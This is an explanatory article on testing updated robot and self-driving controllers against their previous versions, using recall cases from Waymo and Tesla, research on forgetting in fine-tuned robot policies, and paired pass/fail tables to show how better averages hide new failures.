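# Testing an updated robot or driving controller against its previous version to find new failures

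## Controllers, updates and the comparison of two versions

A controller is the software that turns a robot's or vehicle's sensor readings into actions. Developers replace it often, and a new version can do better on average while failing in situations that the old one handled. Developers can find those situations before deployment by running both versions and comparing their behavior. This method, called differential testing, comes from software engineering and needs a good deal of adaptation to suit a machine that moves.

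### What a controller does

A driving controller reads cameras and, in many vehicles, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Many times a second, it sets the steering, accelerator and brake. A manipulation controller takes in camera images and a robot arm's joint positions, and outputs movements of the joints and gripper. Some also take a written instruction, such as Physical Intelligence's Pi0.5. Intel's *Release Notes* for its robotics software kit describe Pi0.5 as a vision-language-action model for varied robot hardware. Engineers call a controller a policy if it has learned its behaviour from data.

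Many driving systems are modular. A perception module finds the objects around the car, a prediction module estimates where they will go, a planning module picks a path, and a control module turns the path into steering and braking. Robots often connect such modules through the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which separate programs exchange messages by publishing and subscribing to them. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (Jiang, Sun and Zheng, 2025), a review of 122 studies, describes perception and prediction in these systems as mostly machine-learned, while planning and control often follow hand-written rules.

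The alternative is to train one network end to end, from sensor input to driving decision. The developers of openpilot, a driver-assistance program from the company comma, switched to this approach. According to their notes for *openpilot 0.11*, in 2021 they began to ship models that used neither lane lines nor hand-coded features.

The choice of design matters to a tester because an engineer can read a modular system's list of detected pedestrians and check it separately from the braking that followed. An end-to-end network may have no such list. In *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), five practitioners at a car maker rated twelve open questions about testing on a five-point scale. The two highest-rated questions, at 4.40 each, were how the architecture affects the testing strategy and how to argue that the testing of an end-to-end system is complete. Five raters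 at one company are a small sample, but all three questions about end-to-end systems scored 4.00 or more.

### What an update changes, and how often

The word "update" covers changes of very different size:

- Training data and method. The new model in *openpilot 0.10* came with three major training changes at once: a new training architecture, improved detection of the car ahead, and compressed images in training.
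- The network's structure. *openpilot 0.10.3* swapped one type of attention layer for another and added new kinds of simulated physical noise to the training. Its developers called both changes minor.
- Size and sensors. NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 2 Super has 32 billion parameters where earlier generations had 10 billion, and it takes in surround cameras where they looked mainly ahead, according to Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*.
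- One module, such as the traffic-light detector, with everything else left alone.
- Configuration, for instance a threshold or a speed limit in a settings file.
- The way the software runs. Intel supplies a script that converts Pi0.5 for its own graphics hardware. A conversion of this sort can leave the training untouched and still shift the numbers slightly, or the moment at which each action arrives.

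Updates are frequent because faults keep appearing in operation and developers keep fixing them. The robotaxi company Waymo (2023) reported that its cars had trouble in very heavy fog in San Francisco. Its engineers evaluated the same scenario with a version released shortly afterwards and concluded that the car would now get through. The company wrote that a single update can resolve a challenge from a couple of weeks earlier.

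The same pace also puts safety evidence out of date, because a test result applies to the version that produced it. The practitioners in the study by Song and colleagues also asked how to build evidence that they could reuse across rapid model iterations and over-the-air updates, and rated that question 3.80. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* that any update can undermine behaviour that engineers had already validated. Software engineers call such a deterioration a regression.

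### Differential testing in ordinary software

A test oracle is the person or thing that determines whether an observed behaviour is acceptable. For a payroll program, the oracle may be a table of correct answers, but much other software has no such table. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the oracle problem as distinguishing the desired behaviour for a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to check every result.

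McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, described a way to cut that labour. His group at the computer maker DIGITAL generated random programs in the language C and fed each one to several compilers, the tools that translate a program into machine instructions. If the compilers' results differed, one of them might have a bug. A script sorted crashes of the compiler under test, endless loops and differing outputs into separate directories, and discarded the cases in which everything ran and the results agreed. Another script then shortened each remaining program, for example by deleting a statement, and reran it to see whether the problem remained. Programs of 500 to 600 lines typically shrank to a few lines, which took 10,000 compilations or more. McKeeman presented this as using computer time to save human effort. The method exposed new bugs every day, most of them in the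 comparison compilers, though a significant number were in DIGITAL's own code.

A disagreement between compilers was only a possible bug, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler and two different outputs can both be correct. McKeeman's group partly handled this problem by adding checks around the arithmetic of each program that produced a disagreement, rerunning it, and discarding it if it had broken the rules of the language. McKeeman also saw a use for differential testing when a company replaces an old compiler. The new one has to reproduce the old behaviour, and the test flags every result that differs, whether the new result is right or wrong.

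That use became common practice at Google. Gulzar, Zhu and Han (2019), in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, surveyed 117 of the company's engineers and analysed the logs of 2,104 such tests. A team runs a trusted "base" version and a modified "test" version on the same input data and compares the outputs. The aim is to confirm that nothing changed that should have stayed the same, and that somebody can explain every remaining difference. Engineers valued the method for catching effects on features they had not meant to change. They also complained that it gives no clear pass or fail and that every new feature produces many expected differences. One respondent had run the same program as both versions, and the test still reported a significant regression. Most of these engineers worked on advertising, search and cloud services, and only one came from Waymo, so the survey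 provides little direct evidence about vehicles, although the complaints apply even more strongly to controllers.

### Two versions of one controller

In controller testing, a scenario takes the place of McKeeman's random program. It specifies the starting state, the surroundings and the other agents. A run is one execution of one version in one scenario. The plan carries over fairly easily, since an engineer can run both versions in the same scenario and compare the runs. Interpreting the results is harder, for several reasons.

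Many different actions may be acceptable in the same situation, such as passing a cyclist or waiting behind. Yousefizadeh and colleagues give the example of a robot in a crowded space that can choose between equally valid paths, and add that human experts sometimes disagree about the correct manoeuvre in a novel situation. Comparing two versions of a single module, however, can be similar to comparing compilers. *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) describes an old and a new traffic-light detector that process the same recorded images. If the old one reports red and the new one green, there is a potential fault, because the light had only one colour.

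Unlike a compiler, a controller also affects its own later inputs. If the new version of a driving controller brakes half a second sooner, its cameras show a different scene from then on, and the car behind may react differently too. In a closed-loop run, where actions have this effect, two versions that start in the same situation may soon be in different ones. Open-loop replay of recorded sensor data avoids this divergence because the controller's actions don't change the recording. Jiang and colleagues note that the timing and order of messages can vary in ROS systems, so even one version may behave differently in two runs of the same scenario.

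Developers often want an updated controller to behave differently from its previous version. Yousefizadeh and colleagues give the example of a driving system trained mainly in suburbs and then tuned for a dense city. It should behave differently at a crowded junction, so counting every difference would mix improvements with new failures. Their method, CoCoMagic, therefore compares how far each version departs from a stated expectation, for example that a car should slow down when fog reduces visibility.

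The old version is also an unreliable standard for judging the new one. McKeeman suggested that a tester with several competing compilers could accept the majority result, but two versions cannot form a majority. Google's teams mostly choose a base that they know to be good, whereas the old version of a controller has known failures, which may be the reason for the update. Agreement between the versions is also weak evidence that they are correct, because they usually share code, training data or both, and so are more likely to share a fault than two compilers from rival firms.

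### Neighbouring kinds of test

Comparing versions differs from regression testing, which usually means rerunning a fixed suite of pass/fail tests. A suite stores situations that somebody has already thought of, with a rule for judging each one. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) presents a refined form that starts from one known failure of a driving system, extracts its root cause and generates controlled variations on it. After an update, engineers rerun these scenarios to learn whether the original fault persists, weakens or disappears. Waymo's check of the San Francisco fog was a simpler example. Such tests can show that a fix worked, but they reveal a fault that the update created elsewhere only if a stored scenario happens to provoke it.

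Testing the new version alone can find faults beyond those already stored. Most research takes this approach. Of the eight search-based methods that Song and colleagues reviewed, only CoCoMagic looked for divergence between versions, while the others looked for scenarios in which a system gets into danger or gets stuck. In a workshop, the practitioners thought that CoCoMagic could support regression testing, but this was a first reaction and they had not tried it. A search on the new version alone finds failures but does not show which of them the old version shared. Running the search separately on each version does not fully solve this problem. As Yousefizadeh and colleagues point out, divergence depends on how both versions behave under the same conditions, and a search that rewards severe failures may use its whole budget on scenarios where both versions fail badly.

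### Why a small change needs a wide test

Simulation and track time cost money, so engineers want to rerun only the tests that an update could affect. In ordinary software they can often do this by tracing which tests execute the changed code. Jiang and colleagues cite BinaryRTS, a tool that excluded up to 74% of tests in a large industrial deployment without missing real faults. This kind of selection assumes locality, meaning that a change affects only the code it touches and whatever depends on that code.

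The review argues that locality does not hold for autonomous systems, because a small change can cascade through perception, planning and control. Suppose an update makes a pedestrian detector more cautious, and it reports a person two camera frames later than before. The unchanged planner receives the message late and brakes late, so the car ends up closer to the person and the detector has to process a view it would not have encountered under the old version. Timing alone can also cause problems, because when several ROS programs consume the same sensor data in a different order, the outcome may depend on which one finishes first. Tracing dependencies helps little here, since nearly every whole-vehicle scenario executes the detector's code and the tool would select nearly all of them. An end-to-end network offers even less to trace, because retraining can change every weight at once.

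This argument rests on how the systems are built. Jiang and colleagues do not count how often small updates have distant effects, and 88 of their 122 studies concern traditional software. They also recommend BinaryRTS for ROS systems, so they evidently think tracing is still useful. But the argument is reason enough to compare versions in scenarios beyond the feature that changed. For example, an update meant for motorway merging also needs scenarios with a stopped school bus, the situation behind one of Waymo's recalls.

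### The steps of a comparison

A full comparison has seven steps. The example here is a table-clearing robot arm whose developers have retrained its policy on extra recordings of cups.

1. Choose the scenarios. They should include cups, but also the plates and cutlery that the old version handled well, and arrangements that nobody has tried.
2. Run both versions on every scenario, from the same starting state and with the same test harness (the simulator, scripts and scoring code around the controller).
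3. Measure the differences, in outcomes such as a dropped plate and in behaviour such as the speed and force of the grip.
4. Judge them. A slower approach to a glass may be an improvement, a fault or neither, and this is where the test oracle comes in.
5. Test the evidence. If the new version dropped a plate once, the developers need repeated runs of both versions to find out whether drops have become more likely.
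6. Locate the cause, which may lie in the new recordings, in another part of the update or in the harness.
7. Decide whether to release the new version, hold it back or restrict where it operates. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before it deploys a safety-relevant software update, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle platform.

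## What counts as a newly introduced failure

Suppose the retrained table-clearing arm drops a wine glass. Its developers can't tell from that run alone whether the update caused the drop. The old version might have dropped the same glass, or dropped it one time in twenty, or never have handled a wine glass. Calling the drop a new failure makes a claim about both versions, so the term needs a checkable definition.

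### Definitions

The simple case is a simulator that produces exactly the same result every time. Each version then either passes or fails a given scenario, and the two results can combine in four ways:

- New failure: the old version passes and the new version fails.
- Fixed failure: the old version fails and the new version passes.
- Inherited failure: both versions fail.
- No failure: both versions pass.

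Real robots don't repeat themselves exactly, and neither do many simulators, so the definition has to use probabilities. Write p_old(s) for the probability that the old version fails in scenario s, and p_new(s) for the probability that the new version does. Scenario s is a new failure if

p_new(s) − p_old(s) > 0

and a fixed failure if the difference is negative. The deterministic definition is the special case in which the probability goes from 0 to 1. In between, a failure can be partly new and partly inherited. If the arm used to drop the glass in 2% of runs and now drops it in 10%, the update accounts for 8 percentage points, and the other 2 were there before.

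A tester learns little about these probabilities from one run of each version. If both versions fail 10% of the time, independently of each other, the old one will pass and the new one fail in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of pairs by chance. Over 1,000 such scenarios, a tester would see about 90 apparent new failures and about 90 apparent fixes, even though the failure rate had not changed. Taken strictly, the definition also counts a rise from 2.0% to 2.1%, which few teams could do enough runs to detect. A team therefore has to choose the smallest increase it cares about, and the choice should depend on the consequences of the failure. It can accept a larger increase in how often a robot drops a spoon than in how often a car drives past a stopped school bus.

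The result also depends on how finely the team describes its scenarios. If s is "a stopped school bus", the probability averages over buses ahead and buses approaching, with and without traffic behind the car. An update could make the controller worse in one of these situations and better in another without changing the average.

Whether a failure counts as new also depends on which old version is the baseline. Researchers who teach robot policies one task after another use different baselines to measure what a policy has lost. *Dream to Remember* (2026) defines "retention" as the change in success relative to the original base policy, and "forgetting" as the drop from the success rate right after the policy learned the task. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) measures the drop from the best rate the policy reached at any earlier stage since learning the task. Suppose three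 successive versions of the arm handle glasses successfully 60%, 90% and 70% of the time. The third version is 10 points better than the first and 20 points worse than the second. For a release decision, the natural baseline is the version now in service, but a team that compares only neighbouring versions can miss a decline that builds up over several releases, because each drop is within its margin.

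### Differences and faults that are not new failures

A change in behaviour, however large, is a new failure only if the test oracle rejects what the updated controller does. The classification therefore depends heavily on what the oracle checks. An oracle that checks only for collisions will accept a run in which the car waits behind a parked van for ten minutes.

A fault can also be discovered after an update that did not cause it, because a growing fleet encounters more rare situations. In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation because of one media report of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. In the document that opened the case, *ODI Resume* (2025), NHTSA noted that Waymo's system was covering about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents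 had happened before. That mileage alone made it plausible that the fault was an old one. Engineers can check by running the earlier version in the reported situation. If it fails just as often, the update did not introduce the fault.

Finally, a controller may fail in a situation that no version was ever designed or trained to handle. By the definitions above, this is an inherited failure, since both versions fail. Comparing the two versions shows no difference, and reverting to any earlier release doesn't help. A company can encounter such a failure without changing the controller, simply by sending its cars onto a new type of road.

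### Waymo's school-bus recall

The Atlanta case belongs to a series of incidents that Waymo traced to a single release, which makes it a good test of the definition. When a manufacturer recalls vehicles in the United States, it files a report with the regulator, and Waymo's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The fault developed as follows:

1. Waymo's driving software already had features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses.
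2. The release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do.
3. With the new predictions, the software of a car that was yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that the car might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The older features then made the car drive on to clear the way, while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

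The first known event came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded before the stop arm had gone back in. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses with the stop arm out. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a hotfix, outside the normal release schedule. It reached all affected vehicles in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December. The recall covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour, dated from 25 September to 14 November, and of no collisions.

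Here, the new version is Waymo's 20 August release, the old version is the one before it, and s is an encounter with a stopped school bus that the software can misread as an obstruction. Waymo's statement that the behaviour "only manifested" with the August release means that p_old(s) was zero and p_new(s) was not. Outsiders have to take this largely on trust, because the filing contains no failure rate per bus encounter for either release. The engineers started from an increased rate, which suggests that cars had occasionally passed stopped buses before, for other reasons. If so, a new mechanism produced an outcome that had already occurred, though less often. Part of the increase may also reflect the school calendar, since American schools reopen in August and September and any fleet then meets more school buses. A paired comparison avoids that problem, because both versions face the same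 buses.

The order of events matters too. The car first slowed or stopped, as it should, and only then drove on. A test that ended once the car had stopped would have recorded a pass for both versions. Testing the prediction module alone might also have missed the fault, because a module can predict better on average and still produce an output that triggers an unsuitable reaction later in the system.

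The hotfix made staying stopped for a school bus with active signals a higher priority than getting out of another vehicle's way, and included other improvements to behaviour around school buses. Comparing it with the August release should show that a failure was fixed. Engineers would also have to compare it with the release before August to find out whether it restored the cars' earlier performance or improved on it.

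### A similar incident with another cause

On the morning of 12 January 2026, about two months after the hotfix, an empty Waymo car passed a school bus that was loading children in Austin, Texas. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal transport accident investigator, reconstructed the event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car, travelling in the opposite direction to the bus, was the first vehicle to stop for it. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles, all human-driven, also passed the bus during the same stop, and nobody crashed.

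This event had the same kind of outcome as those of the previous autumn but, according to this preliminary account, a different cause. The car stopped and asked a remote agent, who gave it a wrong answer. Whether this counts as a new failure depends on what an earlier release would have done. If that release would also have stopped, asked and followed the answer, the failure is inherited. If it would have recognised the signals without asking, the newer software introduced a dependence on the remote agent and, with it, some risk of error. A simulation in which the remote agent always answers correctly could not distinguish the two cases, because both versions would pass.

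The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported when the investigation opened in January that it could take 12 to 14 months, which would mean it ends in early 2027. Ecolo Auto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* described it as still under way in November 2026.

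On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its earlier investigation and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo reported the remedy complete, and the query will examine both the remedy and the causes of the later incidents, according to Reuters reporting in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

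Most incidents came after the hotfix, but this is weak evidence about the failure rate. The faulty release was in broad use for about two months, whereas nearly a year passed between the end of the hotfix and the opening of the query, and a lower rate over a longer period can still produce more incidents. The absence of citations is also weak evidence, because somebody has to record the event and issue a citation. Judging the hotfix fairly would require the number of failures per bus encounter before August, between August and November, and after November. It would also require the cause of each later incident, since the hotfix may have left part of the fault in place, a remote agent may have erred, or a later release may have introduced a new fault.

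### A fault that depended on the computer's state

An older recall shows that a scenario may have to include the car waking from standby as well as the traffic around it. Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla sent firmware 2021.36.5.2 to a limited group of customers testing its "Full Self-Driving" beta software. By the next morning they were reporting false collision warnings and needless automatic braking. According to Tesla's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), one of the car's two computer chips sleeps in certain standby modes to save power. With the new firmware, communication between the chips could break down as the car woke from such a mode. The neural networks that process video on the affected chip then ran less consistently. When other vehicles were around, this could produce false readings of negative velocity, which could trigger the warnings and the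 emergency brake.

The trigger was what the car's computer had been doing before the drive; nothing on the road was unusual. If Tesla's engineers had replayed recorded traffic scenes through both versions on computers that were already fully awake, the two versions could have agreed on every scene. A scenario for this kind of fault therefore has to specify the computer's state as well as the traffic scene, so some runs should begin with the car waking up.

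By Sunday evening Tesla's engineers could reproduce the fault every time by controlling the right condition. The fault had looked sporadic to customers, 39 of whom had sent in reports that were or might be related. A failure that appears in 5% of runs may therefore occur in every run under a condition nobody is recording, and a tester who finds that condition needs far fewer runs to show that the new version is worse.

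Tesla withdrew the release or switched off the affected functions within hours and began sending out a corrected version on Monday. The recall covered 11,728 vehicles, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

### Waymo's recalls of 2026

The school-bus filing limits the recalled software to releases from 20 August up to 5 November 2025, eleven weeks that begin with the release at fault. Two of Waymo's later filings are quite different. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns flooded roads and covers 3,791 vehicles, with systems dating from 17 March 2022 to 20 April 2026. On faster roads, a car that detected possibly impassable water in a lane might slow down but not stop. An unoccupied car did this on 20 April on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo's interim remedy kept cars away from such roads when and where flooding was likely, but did not change how the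 cars drove.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on freeway construction zones, also goes back to 17 March 2022 and covers 3,871 vehicles. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the zone, had prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

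Neither filing ties the fault to a release. Both span about four years, which suggests an inherited gap, something the cars had never handled reliably. But an update in early 2026 could have made an existing weakness worse. The clustering of construction-zone events within a few weeks fits that explanation as well as it fits a change in where the cars were driving. If the faults are inherited, comparing any two releases from those years would have shown no difference, because both versions would have failed in the same way, and finding the faults would have required testing the new version on its own.

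Waymo's construction-zone remedy was itself a risky update because it gave construction zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards. The scenarios that most need retesting are therefore those with the other hazards, such as a stalled truck that the car can only get around by driving past a row of cones. Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June 2026 and returned to freeways from 25 June.

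The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. A new recall covers all 4,488 vehicles, but at the end of November the company was still working on a lasting remedy. On the day it filed that recall, Waymo filed another for intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (Reuters, in The Straits Times) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view.

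Waymo has not said publicly whether the June software left part of the closed-lane fault in place or a later release reintroduced it. Engineers with access to the releases could find out by running three of them (from May, late June and October) on reconstructions of the autumn closures. If all three fail, the June fix never covered these situations, but if only the June version passes, a later change undid the fix.

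### How an update creates failures

In the school-bus case, a changed module activated downstream logic that had been dormant. Testers can look for this before any run fails by logging how often each rule or feature takes effect in the old and new versions. They would notice, for example, if a feature that used to intervene at one stopped bus in a thousand now intervened at one in twenty. This method works only for software with identifiable rules, so it mostly doesn't apply to end-to-end networks.

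Tests for faults that depend on timing or system state, like Tesla's, need to vary the computer's state rather than the road conditions, for example by starting it cold, waking it from standby or running it under heavy load. These faults are a particular concern when an update changes only how the software runs, because a team might then be tempted to skip the driving or manipulation tests altogether.

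A new version can also bring the machine into states that the rest of the system was never tuned for. Suppose the retrained arm lifts cups faster than before. A test of lifting alone would show an improvement, but the cup is still swinging when the unchanged placing routine takes over. Its developers tuned that routine only on cups that hung still, so the coffee spills even though each part works as designed. Replaying old recordings can't reveal such a failure because they contain only the states that the old version reached. Finding it requires closed-loop runs that continue after the changed part has finished.

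With learned controllers, there is one more route, and researchers have measured it many times: retraining can erase a skill.

### Skills lost in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on additional data, usually to teach it something new. This adjusts the same weights that store the older skills, and if the new data doesn't require those skills, they can deteriorate badly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

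*Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) measures how training on new tasks affects performance on old ones. (VLAs are vision-language-action models, such as Pi0.5.) The researchers first fine-tuned policies on ten simulated manipulation tasks, then trained them on new tasks using expert demonstrations of only the new tasks. Success on the new tasks reached 93%, but average success on the old tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6%, with no successes on six of them. With 50 runs per task, differences this large can't be due to chance. Testing only the new tasks would have missed these failures.

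*Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* reports similar results for a policy trained on ten simulated tasks one after another. Under plain sequential fine-tuning, success rates on the first nine tasks fell by 32 to 100 percentage points. The published average drop is 76.8 points, but that figure seems to include the last task, which shows no loss because no training came after it. The average over the other nine is about 85. The range matters to a tester as much as the average. One task kept most of its success while another lost all of it, so a sample of two or three old tasks could easily have given the wrong impression.

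These results all come from simulation. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) also reports severe forgetting when a policy learned from successive sets of demonstrations recorded on real robots, without added measures to prevent forgetting.

The usual precaution is replay, which here means mixing data from the old tasks into the new training, not replaying recordings to test a controller. *RECALL* (2026) compares training with and without replay, using new data that demonstrates how to recover from difficult situations caused by the policy's own actions. In one pair of models, the one trained only on the new data succeeded in 56.4% of runs on tasks the update was meant to leave intact, against 95.6% for the one trained with replay. The model trained without replay also did poorly on the tasks the new data was collected for, succeeding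 in 0.4% of runs against 49.2% with replay. All four figures come from models after the update, so they measure the effect of replay but do not directly give the loss relative to the previous version.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that large policies with extensive earlier training forget much less than small ones trained from scratch, provided that they replay some old data. Performance on old tasks sometimes improved. The heavy losses reported elsewhere don't necessarily contradict this, because the worst of them came from training on new tasks alone. The paper also found that a network can retain knowledge of an old task after its performance has dropped. That may make the repair easier, but a robot that can no longer do the task still has a new failure.

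None of these experiments reproduces a commercial update, and a company that retrains on its complete data should expect smaller losses. But the results do indicate that testers should look for new failures in the older skills that the new training data leave out.

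## Why a better average can hide new failures

An aggregate metric, such as the success rate over a whole test suite, is the quickest way to judge an update, but it doesn't show how many scenarios have stopped working. If the retrained table-clearing arm succeeds in 97% of scenarios and its predecessor succeeded in 96%, the new version fails less often overall, but it may still fail in many scenarios that its predecessor handled.

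### The paired outcome table

A team can count those scenarios if it runs both versions on the same N scenarios and keeps the results side by side. Each scenario then falls into one of four cells:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | a (no failure) | b (new failures) |
| **Old version fails** | c (fixed failures) | d (inherited failures) |

The old version fails in c + d scenarios and the new one in b + d, so the change in the failure rate is

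(b + d)/N − (c + d)/N = (b − c)/N

Inherited failures cancel when the old failure rate is subtracted from the new one, leaving the number of new failures minus the number of fixed ones, divided by N. The change in the average therefore shows only the difference between the two counts, not the size of either. A change of zero could mean that the two versions behave identically, or that the update broke 100 scenarios and repaired 100 others.

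The same cancelling happens when outcomes vary by chance. The expected change in the failure rate is the mean of p_new(s) − p_old(s) over all scenarios, so a rise in failure probability in one scenario offsets a fall in another.

The table needs no extra runs if the team already planned to test both versions on the same scenarios. The team must save every individual result, though, because two success rates aren't enough to reconstruct the four cells.

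### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a team runs two versions of its driving controller on 1,000 simulated scenarios. The old version fails 40 and the new one fails 30, so the failure rate drops from 4% to 3%. The team could truthfully report a quarter fewer failures.

With only these totals, the number of new failures could be anything from 0 to 30. The paired results settle the matter: 18 failures are inherited, 22 are fixed and 12 are new, while both versions pass the other 948 scenarios. Ten of the 12 new failures turn out to lie among the 50 scenarios with a stopped school bus:

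| | Scenarios | Old version fails | New version fails | Inherited | Fixed | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped bus | 50 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| All others | 950 | 39 | 19 | 17 | 22 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 30 | 18 | 22 | 12 |

The failure rate around stopped buses has risen from 2% to 22%. It has roughly halved everywhere else, from 4.1% to 2.0%. The example assumes that each version would give the same results if the tests were rerun.

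### From a better average to a worse controller

The case against relying on the average rests on three premises.

The change in the number of passes equals the number of fixed failures minus the number of new ones, so a better average can hide new failures. How many it hides has to be measured, and the number can be large. *DriveAnchor* (2026) reports an internal closed-loop test of a driving planner before and after a training stage called reward adaptation. Passes rose from 9,441 to 9,656 out of 21,082 cases, or by about one percentage point. The training fixed 969 failures but introduced 754 new ones.

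**Common situations outweigh rare ones.** The overall change in failure rate is the sum of the changes in each scenario category, weighted by that category's share of the suite. In the invented example, stopped buses make up 5% of the suite and their failure rate rises by 20 percentage points, while the rate for the other scenarios falls by 2.1 points. The overall rate therefore falls by about one point (0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 2.1 ≈ −1). Stopped buses would have to make up more than about 9.5% of the suite for the overall rate to rise. Making the suite more like real traffic would worsen the problem. If only one scenario in a thousand had a stopped bus, the overall rate would fall from 4.1% to 2.0%, and the update would look even better with the same fault.

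**A success rate does not measure severity.** Waiting too long at an empty junction and driving past a bus that is letting children off each count as one failure. Training can also turn one kind of failure into another without changing the success rate. *CriticHack* (2026) compares an initial policy for a simple drawer task with the policies produced by five separate runs of further training, which used a visual reward called Robometer. Each trained policy was compared with the initial one on the same 512 starting seeds, giving 2,560 pairs. Among the initial policy's failures that did not involve the wrong object, 302 became successes and another 189 became failures in which the robot acted on the wrong object. Those 189 changes do not affect the success rate.

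The paired table also hides that last result, because all 189 cases go into the cell for inherited failures when both versions failed. For a robot that sorts medicines, picking the wrong bottle is much worse than picking none, so a team has to record whether each run failed and how.

If all three premises hold, an update can lower the failure rate while making a rare and serious situation far more dangerous. The average would still be the right measure if every failure were equally bad and the test suite matched the situations met in service. In that case, an update that fixed 22 scenarios and broke 12 would reduce the total harm. The average can mislead more as failures differ more in severity, and driving failures differ enormously.

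### Would a finer metric be enough?

One reply is that the team in the example used too crude a metric. Reporting a failure rate for each scenario category would have made the rise from 2% to 22% obvious. Weighting failures by severity would also have worked. Suppose that passing a stopped bus counts w times as much as any other failure. The old version's score is then 39 + w and the new version's is 19 + 11w, so the new version scores worse for any w above 2, and few people would set w at 2 or lower.

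Both remedies help, but only with categories and weights that somebody chose in advance. The failure rate for a category is still an average, so improvements can still hide new failures within it. Suppose the team had sorted its scenarios by type of road and put the 50 bus scenarios in a category with 250 others from residential streets. If failures among those 250 fell from 15 to 5, that drop would cancel the rise in bus failures. The category's total would stay at 16, and the report would show no change.

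In *DriveAnchor*, passes rose by 8 among 3,084 intersection-turn cases, but the category table does not show how many cases went from fail to pass and how many from pass to fail, so the gain could hide new failures. Passes fell in only one of the five listed categories, "Other", by 30. That drop is under one percentage point and may be chance, but a catch-all category gives an engineer very little information about what failed.

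Choosing weights requires the same foresight. A weight for passing stopped buses has an effect only if the test oracle registers the pass as a failure. The weight would have had no effect in a test that ended once the car had stopped.

Even if a team replaces pass and fail with a graded measure, it can miss new failures by choosing the wrong measure. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for successive updates of learned driving planners, covers 24 series of updates, 12 for each of two planners. The updates generally lowered closed-loop scores on groups of scenarios that the planners had not yet been trained on. Average displacement error, a common open-loop metric, measures how far a planned path lies from a reference path. For one of the planners, PlanTF, it showed no such loss in 6 of the 12 series.

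If the team keeps splitting its categories, it eventually reaches one scenario per category, which is the paired table. It can then list the new failures and look for what they have in common, without having to guess beforehand where they will be. If ten of 12 new failures involved buses, for example, that would immediately suggest a pattern. The team still needs some foresight, because the suite has to include stopped buses and the oracle has to reject driving past them. The method also takes more work. One person can watch 12 recordings in an afternoon, but 754 new failures need sorting before anyone can make sense of them, and the categories are useful again for that sorting.

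### Negative flips in classifiers

Research on image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture, gave the new-failure cell a name some years ago. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, called an image a negative flip if the old model labelled it correctly and the new model gets it wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of such images in the whole test set:

negative flip rate = b/N

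In the invented example, the rate of new failures is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. The rate of fixed failures is 2.2%, so the average improves by one percentage point.

Yan and colleagues measured how often several kinds of update introduced new errors on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Replacing a network called ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 cut the error rate by 4.39 points, from 30.24% to 25.85%. Of all the images, the new network correctly labelled about 9.3% that the old one had got wrong, but mislabelled 4.89% that the old one had got right.

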